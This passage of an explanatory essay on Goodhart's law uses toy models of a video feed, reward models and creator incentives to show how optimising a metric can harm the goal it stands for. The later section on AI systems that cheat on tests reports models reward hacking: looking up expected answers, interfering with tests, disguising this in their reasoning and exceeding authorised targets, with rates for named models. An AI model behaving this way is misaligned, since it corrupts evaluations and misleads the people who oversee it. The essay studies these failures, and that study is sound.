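They prove this for cases where the goal varies more than the error, and the expected goal then rises without limit. The quantity a + c is the covariance between M and G, so it is positive whenever the metric and the goal are positively correlated before selection. Under joint normality, hard selection is therefore harmful only if the metric and the goal were negatively correlated before selection.

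Their second case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is lower. Before selection, the goal averages 1. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the company accepts only options that score above 100, the goal averages about 0.0001 among accepted options when the error's density falls as 1/x³, and about 0.000001 when it falls as 1/x⁴. The lighter tail gives a worse result because, in this model, it makes an error of a given size a sign of a much worse option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's conclusion that thick tails are the danger therefore depends partly on their assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

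Even normal scores can do serious harm if wrong answers vary more than right ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions that have right and wrong answers. A reward model picks the best of n answers from a language model. Let the scores of right answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers μ₂ and σ₂. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly:

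n = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this number is e², or about 7 answers. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, it is e⁸, or about 3,000. A developer who tested the reward model on 100 answers per question might see the decline in the first case and would probably miss it in the second.

### Which employee is right

If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, the colleague who blames the optimising is wrong. In the normal case, half of the winner's score is error, but the company should still choose the winner. The employee who blames the metric is right that a more accurate one would help, but the shortfall doesn't show that the company should have ignored this one.

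With heavy-tailed error, the colleague can have a good case. In the example where the correlation is 0.999, the same metric gives an average benefit of 0.99 when the company accepts one feed in 60, and 0.52 when it accepts one in 28 million. If the company knows how its errors are distributed and still chooses the stricter rule, it is misusing the metric, even though the large errors were there from the start.

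The company could satisfy both of them by counting every score above 1 as 1. All the feeds scoring 1 or more would then tie, and a random choice among them would bring an average benefit of 0.99. The company would have to know that no feed is worth more than 1.

A cap on scores would be a bad idea if the goal itself had a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades shares, where real profits and losses are sometimes enormous. If its developers capped the reward, the system would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. When the goal has a thicker tail than an independent error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results favour selecting as hard as possible, because the highest scores mostly come from options that really are exceptional.

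### Measuring the tails

Measuring the errors directly means scoring many options, finding out how good each one really is, and looking at the largest differences between score and true value. This takes a lot of work, and the errors that matter most are the rarest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) takes a similar approach to best-of-n, comparing the rank a metric gives each candidate with its true outcome. This method needs labelled outcomes, whereas researchers can examine the tail of the metric without knowing the goal.

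The Hill estimator is one tool for measuring how heavy a tail is. It takes the k highest scores, divides each by the next score down from that group, and averages the logarithms of the results. If the tail follows a power law, this average should settle at a steady positive value as k varies. Studies don't all mean the same thing by a heavy tail, though. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) limits scores to between 0 and 1 and uses the term to mean that many responses score near the maximum.

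Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's rewards for 16,000 responses from a language model looked approximately normal, as did the other, smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random strings of text. Starling's rewards for random strings were harder to interpret but still consistent with a light tail. Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for text that Starling would score very highly. Replacing 1% of responses with the best text from this search would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats.

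This is fairly good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart wasn't a danger for Starling on responses like these. It is weaker evidence about the errors, because Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards, not how far they differed from the truth. They argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because two heavy tails would rarely cancel out. They also accept that a better search might find higher rewards.

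Kwa and colleagues don't think the errors are independent of true value, and Yano and colleagues have evidence that supports them. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a maths or programming problem. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which is the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall as selection on the score gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value also explains why true performance fell when OpenAI's researchers optimised hard against small reward models. Light-tailed, independent errors would not have caused that fall.

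## What happens when a metric is pushed beyond the conditions where it was checked?

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a metric and the goal changes at extreme values of the metric. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball within the ordinary range of heights, but this trend doesn't hold at extreme heights. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. A coach who knew only his height and extrapolated from people of ordinary height would have wrongly expected him to be a superb player.

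Extremal Goodhart differs from regressional Goodhart roughly as extrapolation differs from interpolation. In the regressional case, the company picks from feeds much like those it has already studied, so it has some idea how large the errors are and can discount high scores accordingly. In the extremal case, it applies what it learnt from ordinary feeds to feeds of another kind. Even if its scores contain no random noise, it can't judge how much to discount them from the errors it has measured so far.

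### Too simple a model, or a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant identify two causes of extremal failure, one of which is a model that is too simple for the extremes. For example, someone might fit a straight line to a curved relationship because the curve is barely visible in the available data. Selecting for high scores then favours options where the curve matters.

Suppose a feed that keeps people for m minutes a day gives each of them m − m⁴/1,000,000 units of benefit. The company has tried only feeds that keep people for 20 to 30 minutes a day, and it counts every minute as one unit of benefit.

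| Minutes a day (the metric) | Units of benefit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 29.2 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 47.0 | 13.0 |
| 90 | 24.4 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

The metric is off by less than one unit on every feed the company has tried. Optimising it helps users up to about 63 minutes and harms them beyond that. Correcting for the errors the company has seen would lower the 90-minute feed's score by a unit or two, but that score is 66 units too high.

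The other cause is a change of regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention that wind speed depends on height differently near the ground and above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule that is correct at low altitude fails higher up. In the feed example, people might give up only idle time for the first 60 minutes and then start to lose sleep, which would reduce the benefit by 50 units. The benefit would be m up to 60 minutes and m − 50 beyond, so a 61-minute feed would bring 11 units.

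More data can help with the first cause, because the missing term slightly affects the feeds the company already has. If the benefit varies between users with a standard deviation of 20 units, a survey of 2,500 people could just about detect an error of 0.8 at 30 minutes, and a much larger survey could begin to show how the error grows. But data from feeds under 60 minutes can't show what happens when people lose sleep, so someone would have to know about that effect already or try a longer feed.

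Raising the metric gradually also works better against the first cause. If the company moves up in steps of 10 minutes and checks the benefit each time, with the curve it sees the benefit fall from 47.0 units at 60 minutes to 46.0 at 70, and can turn back having lost one unit. With the change of regime, the same step cuts the benefit from 60 units to 20. The company can still reverse the change, but even a one-minute step wouldn't have made the drop any smaller.

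### Metrics that leave something out

These examples assume that benefit falls at high scores. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect such a fall: resources are limited, and a proxy usually covers only some of what people value.

In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of them. The person prefers more of any feature if the others stay the same, but increasing any feature uses more of a limited supply of resources. Each feature has a lowest possible value. The machine raises the proxy as far as the resources allow, and the model assumes little else about how it does so.

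One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise revenue plus engagement quality. The table shows one path the system could take. Its figures were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and no feature can fall below zero.

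| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Step 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Step 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Step 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises at every step, while overall value rises at first and then falls well below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern when they ran their example, where optimising any pair of the four features eventually did harm.

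The two zeros in the last row follow from the structure of the model. Suppose diversity were still at 1 when the proxy reached its maximum. The system could lower diversity slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed attention and screen space to raise revenue, which would raise the proxy. So the proxy can't have been at its maximum. The same argument applies to any omitted feature above its lowest value, however much people care about it, so a system that settles on a maximum must have driven every omitted feature to its minimum.

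Maximising a proxy can drive another valuable feature to its minimum without doing harm. Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, where x + y can be at most 5 and value is x + 2y. Someone who maximises y alone drives x to its minimum. This is the right thing to do, because each unit of x given up makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

### Neth's example

Neth also works through a case where it does. Let x be happiness and y beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. Let value be x + y, and let the cost be 2^x + 2^y, which can be at most 20. Each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before, so value is highest when the two features are equal. The best state has 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the value is about 6.64.

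Beauty is hard to measure, so someone maximises happiness alone. At the maximum, y is 0 and 2^x is 19, which makes x about 4.25 and the value also 4.25. If she starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a value of 6, she could pass through these states on the way:

| x | y | Value | Units of y lost per further unit of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 9 |
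| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | no y left to lose |

At the start she is using 16 of the 20 units, so she can raise x without changing y, and value rises by exactly as much as the proxy. Once she reaches the ceiling, she has to give up some y for every further gain in x, and the amount of y she gives up per unit of x keeps growing. She gives up two units of y for the last quarter of a unit of x.

If she starts at x = 2 and y = 2 instead, the value is 4, and the same end point is a slight improvement. So whether maximising the proxy makes things worse depends on the starting point as well as the proxy. She would still have done better to stop at x = 4 and y = 2, where the value is 6.

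Neth defines two measures of how much value she loses by maximising the proxy. Ideal proxy loss, the best possible value minus the value at the proxy's maximum, is about 2.4 units for both starting points. Actual proxy loss, the value at the start minus the value at the proxy's maximum, is 1.75 for the first starting point and −0.25 for the second.

If finding out the true value function took less than 2.4 units, she would do better to find it out and maximise it than to maximise the proxy. This favours the employee who wants a better metric, but only if the alternative is maximising the proxy. From the first starting point, she could instead raise x as far as possible without lowering y, and get 6.58. Knowing the true value function would then be worth only 0.06 units more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in general, if a machine keeps every omitted feature where it was, a suitable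 proxy for the remaining features can't be over-optimised. They add that it is difficult to make a machine do this when the omitted features are numerous and unknown.

### When does maximising the proxy do harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem relies on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Roughly, if someone keeps changing the world in any one direction, the result must eventually either require more resources than are available or fall below any given level of value. This can happen because each additional unit of a feature adds less value, or takes more resources, than the last. Under this condition, if a feature that the proxy omits can fall far enough, maximising the proxy will eventually push overall value down to any level, however low. They also prove that incomplete proxies are always this dangerous only if Compactness holds.

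Neth thinks Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that the omitted feature can fall far enough for the theorem to apply. His example satisfies Compactness, yet someone who starts at x = 2 and y = 2 ends up better off, because beauty, the omitted feature, can't fall below zero.

The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state has a value below zero, the world can keep changing forever in some feasible direction without its value falling below zero. Neth shows that this exclusion is a mistake by rescaling x + y to run from 0 to 1 while keeping all states in the same order. Compactness then fails, but maximising happiness still leads from a better state to a worse one.

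He proposes two conditions in its place, neither of which needs a numerical scale of value.

- Minimal Balance: in every state that is best overall, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimums, so it misses the best outcome if Minimal Balance holds, and leaves people worse off than they are now if Actual Balance holds. Both conditions hold if she starts at x = 3 and y = 3, because the best she can do without any beauty is 4.25. If she starts at x = 2 and y = 2, only Minimal Balance holds.

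Neth applies this to a university department that counts its publications. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are each a little less significant. But if no number of utterly insignificant papers would be worth as much as its present work, Actual Balance holds. Maximising the count will then eventually do harm, for example by leading staff to publish many versions of the same paper.

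These results show where optimisation ends up, but not how soon the harm begins. The model also leaves out uncertainty and other people's reactions, and assumes that whoever is optimising can lower the omitted features. If users' well-being depended mostly on their jobs and families, a feed that maximised revenue might never push their well-being near its minimum. Neth accepts that such a lack of control can prevent the failure, but thinks it unwise to count on that.

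### Why the early tests go well

A proxy that omits something important can still pass every test run while resources are plentiful. Suppose someone tests happiness as a proxy in states where x and y both lie between 0 and 3, and her resources cover all of these states. If the two features vary independently and evenly over that range, the correlation between the proxy and value is 0.71. Raising x while y stays the same always raises value by the same amount. None of her tests reaches the limit of her resources, so none shows that she will have to trade one feature for the other. A reply in the discussion of *Constructing Goodhart* similarly points out that, in a comparable example, increasing x helps over most of the space and problems begin at the boundary.

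The post argues that real organisations usually start at the boundary. Suppose a factory's managers count nails, although the nails' size and strength matter too. Everyone immediately agrees to any change that improves one of these without harming the others, so after a while only trade-offs are left. Making more nails then means making smaller or weaker ones. This may still be worthwhile if the factory has been too perfectionist and makes too few, but managers who keep pushing for more will eventually go past the best balance. By contrast, if a factory had picked its mould at random and was turning out giant, useless nails, a smaller mould would give it more nails and better ones.

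This is some reason to expect Actual Balance to hold in established organisations, where years of argument between departments have kept the unmeasured qualities at a reasonable level. But the post relies on reasoning rather than data, and many organisations probably leave easy improvements untouched.

In AI research, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the contrast between early and late results to define a hackable proxy. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, which is a familiar way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. For example, higher average traffic speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but a policy trained to maximise average speed did worse than typical human driving. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025),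 in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, mention one way this could happen, in which cars block the on-ramps and keep other traffic off the highway.

One remedy is to stay near the behaviour on which the correlation between the proxy and the goal was observed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a training method that keeps the system closer to the base policy when the correlation is weaker, with a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Another remedy is to test the proxy in the conditions where people will use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends this because a correlation among ordinary outcomes doesn't show that maximising the proxy will maximise the goal.

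In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider how much harm a very capable AI system could do when it pushes a metric beyond the conditions where it was checked. A robot with a random, untrained controller will fall over, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised a random reward would rearrange the world to obtain it, probably beyond recognition. They prove that, under certain conditions, any fixed objective based only on outcomes leads to a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

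This supports the colleague who would optimise less, but only where the proofs' conditions hold. The proofs assume that the system knows how its environment works and finds the exact maximum. Marklund and colleagues also have in mind settings where nearly all possible outcomes are much worse for people than the present. A real system that can reach only a small fraction of possible outcomes may stay well within familiar conditions.

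### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how someone could avoid the harm by changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds. They define the sensitivity of a feature as the extra value from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost:

sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Here U is overall value, C is cost and sᵢ is the level of the feature. In the recommendation example, a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the features at the lowest levels are most worth raising. At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 1/2 and well-being has a sensitivity of 1/14.

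If the proxy covers the most sensitive features, a small enough increase in it also raises overall value. This assumes the machine is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted feature only to raise the proxy as much as possible. Without that assumption, a machine could wreck diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. As the sensitivities change, the person chooses a new proxy, so the machine has to change the world slowly enough for her to keep up.

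These steps improve on the starting point but may not lead to the best state. To reach it, each new proxy should contain the most sensitive feature and the least sensitive one, while the machine holds all the others fixed. In the example, the first proxy would be revenue plus well-being, with engagement quality and diversity both fixed at 5. The squares of revenue and well-being can then add up to at most 50, so the machine sets both at 5. Overall value reaches its maximum of 20 without any further updates.

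Neth objects that this requires measurements that designers lack, which is why they needed a proxy in the first place. In the example, the first proxy includes well-being, which the designers had left out because it was so hard to measure. They also need a way to track diversity so that they can keep it fixed. To calculate the sensitivities, they have to measure the goal itself, because they need to know how overall value responds to each feature. The result also depends on Compactness, which Neth has already rejected. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves say that the assumptions present complex challenges in practice.

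The designers may be able to get part of the benefit with less information. Moving a little of the budget from a less sensitive feature to a more sensitive one raises overall value whatever the exact figures are, so they need to know only which feature is more sensitive. They might be confident that revenue deserves more weight when it is at 1 and less when it is at 7, even if they can't put a number on well-being. Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes avoid the failure, and his proposal, chill optimization, requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse.

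Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have tested a method that relies on comparisons of this kind. A person writes a reward function, and a system learns to maximise it. People then compare pairs of behaviours, one from the trained system and one from a trusted reference policy, and choose the one they prefer. The method learns a correction to the reward from their choices, mainly by lowering the reward for steps that had earned too much, and then repeats the process. People don't need to measure what the reward function left out, as long as they can recognise a bad result. They also see what the system does after optimisation, when the errors are likely to be largest.

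On a set of tasks designed to show reward hacking, this method matched or beat all the alternatives that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried. It also needed substantially fewer comparisons to learn good behaviour. But a formula supplied the preferences, so the experiments don't show how often real people would notice that something was wrong.

### Was the error always there?

Suppose the company has moved its users to the 90-minute feed and found that they are worse off. An employee who blames the metric can correctly say that the error existed before anyone built the feed.

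But she couldn't have used this fact to choose a metric beforehand. On every feed the company had tried, minutes alone and minutes with the right correction gave scores within one unit of each other, so she could have recommended the corrected metric only if she already knew the correction. The company can now use the results from the 90-minute feed to build a better metric for its next decision, but that feed has already harmed users.

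The company doesn't need to know the error to follow the colleague's advice to stay close to the feeds it has tried, but the advice doesn't specify how far from those feeds it can safely go.

Actual Balance suggests a more precise question, which the company can ask before it has any data from extreme feeds. Does the metric omit anything that the feed could damage and without which no feed would be acceptable? If the staff would reject any feed that left the community's well-being as low as it could go, however much money it made, they have good reason to expect that maximising revenue and engagement will eventually leave things worse than they are today, even if every test so far has gone well. The employee then knows what to try to add to the metric, and her colleague has a reason to stop well short of the maximum. They can't ask the question about something nobody has thought of, such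 as sleep. To limit such harm, the company can try each new feed on a small number of users for long enough to see how they fare before releasing it to everyone.

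## What happens when people or AI systems respond to the metric?

Testing a new feed on a few users can show whether it makes them sleep less, but not how video makers will respond to it. Few makers change their videos for 1% of the audience. Once everyone has the new feed, makers have a reason to produce different videos, and the test results may no longer apply. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that many publishers respond to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture.

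Responses like these are the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. In the causal form, the person in charge makes the metric inaccurate by intervening to raise it. Both forms can affect a metric that was accurate while people only observed it.

### Longer answers and better answers

A question-and-answer website might find that its longer answers tend to be better, probably because people who know more about a subject have more to say and also write better answers. If length itself has no effect on quality, telling everyone to write more will make answers longer but no better, because it doesn't increase what the writers know.

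To put numbers on this, let each fact a writer knows take 20 words to explain and add one unit of quality. Writers know five facts on average, and nobody knows more than ten. If the site then makes every answer 200 words long, people will pad:

E[quality given length = 200] = 10

E[quality given do(length = 200)] = 5

The "do" means that someone set the length instead of observing it. The site could safely have shown readers the longest existing answer, since that would have been the best one. The site could find the difference between the two lines by asking a random half of the writers for longer answers, but not by collecting a million more existing answers.

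Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal intervention. Padding is metric manipulation, which changes only the metric. The site could also teach its writers more about their subjects. This acts on the shared cause of length and quality, so answers become both longer and better. But once all the writers know the same facts, the remaining differences in length come from style, so length no longer helps readers pick the best answer. The third kind acts on an intermediary between the goal and the metric. If good answers earn thanks from readers, and thanks determine an answer's score, the site could break the link between quality and score by giving every answer 50 automatic thanks.

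This can happen even when no one is mistaken about how the system works. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. They describe the failure as "induced by the regulator's action".

Raising the metric can also do harm. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students will probably ask more questions, many of which will waste everyone's time.

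### Sponsors and cobra hunters

The teacher's students are responding to an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant separate such cases from ones where people exploit a metric without any reward from the person who uses it, and they link the latter to Campbell's law. Their model has two equations:

regulator's metric = regulator's goal + X

agent's metric = agent's goal × X

For the feed, X is the part of viewing time that doesn't reflect benefit. It can be negative, since some videos bring more benefit than their viewing time suggests. A drinks company that wants people to see its brand knows that the feed ranks videos by minutes watched, so it sponsors videos that score high on brand exposure multiplied by X, such as cliffhangers with its bottles on the table. If X averages zero, the company can't infer exposure from this score across all videos, because the positive and negative values cancel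 out. Among the videos that the feed promotes, though, X is mostly positive, so the score rises with exposure and the platform's own ranking delivers the advertising.

When the regulator does offer a reward, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect. In the normal kind, people change a cause of the metric that the regulator ignored because it had never varied. For example, nobody farmed cobras before there was a reward for dead ones. In the non-causal kind, people only select from what already exists, but the reward makes them select hard. Hunters might bring back thousands of wild snakes from remote places where cobras are plentiful but would never have met a person.

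### A creator with ten hours a week

An example can show how behaviour shifts as a metric gains weight. A video creator has 10 hours a week and spends q of them on quality and b on bait, such as misleading thumbnails. Each extra hour on either has less effect than the one before.

- A panel that watches whole videos gives hers a rating of 10√q.
- The video gets 10√q + 20√b thousand clicks.
- Viewers get 10√q − b units of benefit, because bait annoys them.

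The platform ranks videos by a score with a weight of w on clicks and 1 − w on the panel's rating:

score = (1 − w)·10√q + w·(10√q + 20√b) = 10√q + 20w·√b

The creator gets the highest score when an extra minute would add the same amount to it whichever way she spent it. This happens when b = 4w²q, so she spends q = 10/(1 + 4w²) hours on quality.

| Weight on clicks | Hours on quality | Hours on bait | Clicks (thousands) | Benefit |
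|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 56.6 | 26.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 67.1 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 70.7 | 6.1 |

While the platform ignores clicks, nobody makes bait, and clicks match benefit exactly for every creator, however long they work. One who works 4 hours gets 20,000 clicks and brings 20 units of benefit, and one who works 9 hours gets 30,000 clicks and brings 30 units. Anyone who checked clicks against benefit at this stage would conclude that the metric was perfect. Once the platform puts full weight on clicks, the metric is off by almost 65 units. If the creators all have the same hours, they all make the same switch to bait and none rises in the ranking, so viewers lose and no creator gains.

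Giving the metric a small weight does little damage here, because at small weights the loss grows roughly with the square of the weight. At a weight of 0.05, viewers lose only about 0.3 units.

A creator with a fixed 10 hours can add bait only by cutting quality, but real creators can work more or less. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) finds that bait and quality tend to rise together when creators can vary their effort. In its model, viewers skip a video that is worse for them than watching nothing, so a creator who adds bait must also add enough quality to keep them. In survey data on tweets from 1,730 people, angrier tweets got slightly more likes. This is weak evidence that bait and quality rise together, since anger may attract likes by itself.

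The extra quality doesn't leave viewers better off, because creators add only enough to make up for the bait. Suppose all viewers are alike and a video made with no effort is worth 1 unit to each of them. If the platform recommends videos at random, creators gain nothing from effort, and viewers get the whole unit. If it ranks by engagement, creators add bait until some or all of that unit is gone, so viewers can do worse than under random recommendations. Immorlica and colleagues also show that once creators respond, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality, even though it would produce the most from a fixed set of videos.

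Other creators may also join the platform. In a toy model from *After One-Click Video* (2026), the amount of new content triples, and all the added content is mass-produced to pass the platform's trial-viewing test. Good content then makes up about 7% of the top pool.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) cites press reports of such responses after Facebook changed its feed in 2018. BuzzFeed's chief executive warned that the change was boosting junk and divisive content, and political messaging in Poland became more negative. These reports don't establish how much of the shift in content came from creators making different posts and how much from Facebook choosing differently among the posts it had.

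### Rules that allow for the response

In machine learning, strategic classification is the study of predictors that people change their behaviour to satisfy. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If schools chose pupils by how many books their parents owned, parents could buy an attic full of unread books.

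They model this as a game with two moves. The school publishes a rule, and each applicant then changes her features if admission is worth the effort to her. The school wants its decisions to be right about what applicants were like before the changes. In an example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), applicants with a score of 50 or more are qualified. If each applicant is willing to raise her score by up to 2 points to get in, a published pass mark of 50 admits everyone who started at 48 or above. A pass mark of 52 admits only those who started at 50 or above, so every decision is correct. But qualified applicants who started below 52 now have to raise their scores to get in.

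The main result of Hardt and colleagues generalises this to cases where the cost of changing from x to y has the form max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)). Books fit this form, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Applicants will always move to the cheapest position that passes. The school therefore loses nothing by considering only rules with a single cut-off on c₂, and it can use past applicants to estimate which cut-off will cause the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded. With enough past applicants, it can get as close as it likes to the accuracy of the best possible published rule.

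That accuracy may still be poor. If books were free, every family could have enough to qualify, so the school could only admit everyone or nobody. The school also needs to know the costs, though perhaps only roughly. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when the cost estimates were quite inaccurate and there was little gaming. Hardt and colleagues also prove that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for costs in general, so probably no fast method always works.

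In this model every change is gaming, but a school might be pleased if the parents read the books. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can lead people to make real improvements. In their example, a student can cheat on a test, copy homework or study. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of study adds 2 to both. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than studying does. If each mark counts for half, an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5 points to the final grade and an hour of study adds 2, so the student will study. Studying remains the best choice as long as the test's weight is between a third and two thirds.

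Two metrics that people can easily game may therefore make a good one together if honest effort raises both. But if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, no weighting would make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no weighted sum of the marks can do this, no other rule that rewards higher marks can either. The teacher would then need to measure something else.

### AI systems that cheat on tests

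AI systems also respond to metrics during training. They don't need aims of their own to do so, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers often train coding systems by rewarding them for writing programs that pass a set of tests. Passing is good evidence that a program works if its author was trying to solve the problem. But a system may also pass by finding the expected answers or interfering with the tests, which is a form of reward hacking.

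*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which this behaviour became more common as training went on in all four models tested. Telling the models not to do it delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it, and their written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding a metric can produce the behaviour. But the researchers had given the models information about the testing environment, so the experiments are weaker evidence of how often models would find such loopholes unaided.

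Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested leading models on unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly all the models still searched for the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut they had learnt in training environments that did leak answers. That seems plausible, although Gui tested finished models and did not observe their training.

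Other tests have produced very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives AI systems tool-use tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of a system card from the AI company Anthropic, gives cheating rates on coding problems that have no honest solution, with and without an instruction not to cheat. OpenAI built a test of whether a system acts outside its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible.

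| Test | System | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with tools | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Tasks with tools | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% (37.5% with the instruction) |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% (20.0% with the instruction) |
| Exceeding the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards | 48% |
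| Exceeding the authorised target | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates, because they depend on the tasks, the opportunities to cheat and the definition of cheating. It also compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, but treats the comparison as only suggestive. DeepSeek-V3's rate was just 0.6%. Even a single test can be hard to score. Anthropic (2025) had to correct the figures for impossible coding tasks in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

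Cheating can also make it hard to tell what a system can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described such a case in a 26 June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to estimate a system's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the system completes half the time. It defines cheating as trying to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

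| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a system's ability, because the system might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the system may be unable to do, and discarding such attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing systems. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

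### Does targeting the metric reveal error or create it?

People who blame the metric say that hard optimisation reveals errors that were already there. This reasonably describes the feed that costs people sleep, since it would have done so whenever anyone built it. It doesn't fit the creator example. Clicks matched benefit on every existing video, and nobody had a reason to make videos that would break the match until ranking by clicks gave creators one. The ranking therefore created the error, and the same applies to the padded answers.

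A defender of the view could point out that clicks would always have overrated a bait video if anyone had made one. But that is a vulnerability, which causes no error until someone makes such a video. The distinction matters in practice because the company can find errors by comparing the metric with the goal on existing videos, but to find vulnerabilities it has to work out what else people could make and whether they would want to.

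The distinction is less clear for coding tests. A program that cheats would have passed a flawed test at any time, and the developers could have discovered this by writing such a program themselves. Training doesn't change the score a cheating program gets, but it can make such programs common rather than rare.

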